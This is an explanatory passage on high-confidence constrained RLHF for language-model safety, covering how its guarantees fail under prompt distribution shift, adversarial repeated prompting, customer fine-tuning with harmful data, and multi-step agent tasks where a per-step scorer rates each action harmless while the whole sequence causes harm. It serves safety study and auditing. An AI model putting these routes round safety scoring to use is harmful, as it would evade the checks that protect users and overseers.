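The guarantee of HC-RLHF assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The HC-RLHF paper points out that harmful prompts may become more common after release, or that people may rephrase them to avoid detection. The earlier example, with 95% and 5% of prompts, has no margin for such a shift. If the share of bad prompts rises from 5% to 10%, the average falls from 0 to −0.1 even though the model is unchanged, and at 20% it is −0.3.

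Someone who wants a harmful answer can choose the prompts on which the model is weakest, rather than drawing prompts at random, and ask repeatedly. If one of these prompts produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one. A constraint that held on every known prompt would still hold if people used those prompts more or less often, but it might not hold on a new prompt unlike the training data.

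Constrained training can still help on unfamiliar prompts. Chittepu and colleagues tested their models on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour, which they hadn't used to train or choose models. In comparisons scored by GPT-4o-mini, the *Safe RLHF* model was less harmful than its starting model 68% of the time and more harmful 12% of the time. The tail-weighted version of RAD won 29% of comparisons with *Safe RLHF* and lost 25%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Two other versions that emphasised high costs did better: one won 28% and lost 20%, and the other won 30% and lost 21%. These comparisons rank the models but don't measure how often any of them complies with a harmful request.

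A guarantee also applies only to the weights that the developer tested. Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B to classify film reviews, with harmful examples equal to 5% of the fine-tuning budget. Plain fine-tuning raised the share of flagged responses from 35% to about 43%. A developer who lets customers fine-tune a model would have to test each resulting version.

The training problem treats a prompt and a single response as a complete episode, but in a long task with tools, an agent that browses, runs programs or sends messages changes the situation in which it acts next. A scoring model can rate each step as harmless even when the steps together cause harm. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action over 1,000 steps is 63%. A constraint for such tasks would have to apply to the whole sequence of steps and would need a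 scoring model that can judge that sequence.

### What an explicit threshold adds

An outside auditor who has the prompts, the scoring model and the threshold can repeat the measurement on the released model and see whether it passes. The auditor can also calculate the average for each category of prompt and for the worst tenth of responses, which would expose the 5% of bad prompts in the example. Training on a fixed weighted sum sets no threshold to check against, although a developer can always add a separate release test.

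*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* reviews older systems that handled the trade-off between helpfulness and safety in different ways. According to the paper, Glaese and co-authors (2022) and Mu and co-authors (2024) combined the outputs of separate helpfulness and safety models directly. It says in one place that Touvron and co-authors (2023), who developed Meta's Llama 2, did the same, and in another that they used the safety model as a constraint. The review doesn't mention a multiplier that adjusts during training in any of these three systems. They date from 2022 to 2024, so they are a poor guide to what leading laboratories do now.

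A stable optimiser makes an audit more informative. If the final policy oscillates, whether it passes a test may depend only on when training stopped. If training reliably reaches the constrained solution, the developer can look for the cause of a failure in the scores, the prompts or the threshold. Last-iterate convergence also lets the auditor test the one model that people will use, instead of every model in a mixture.
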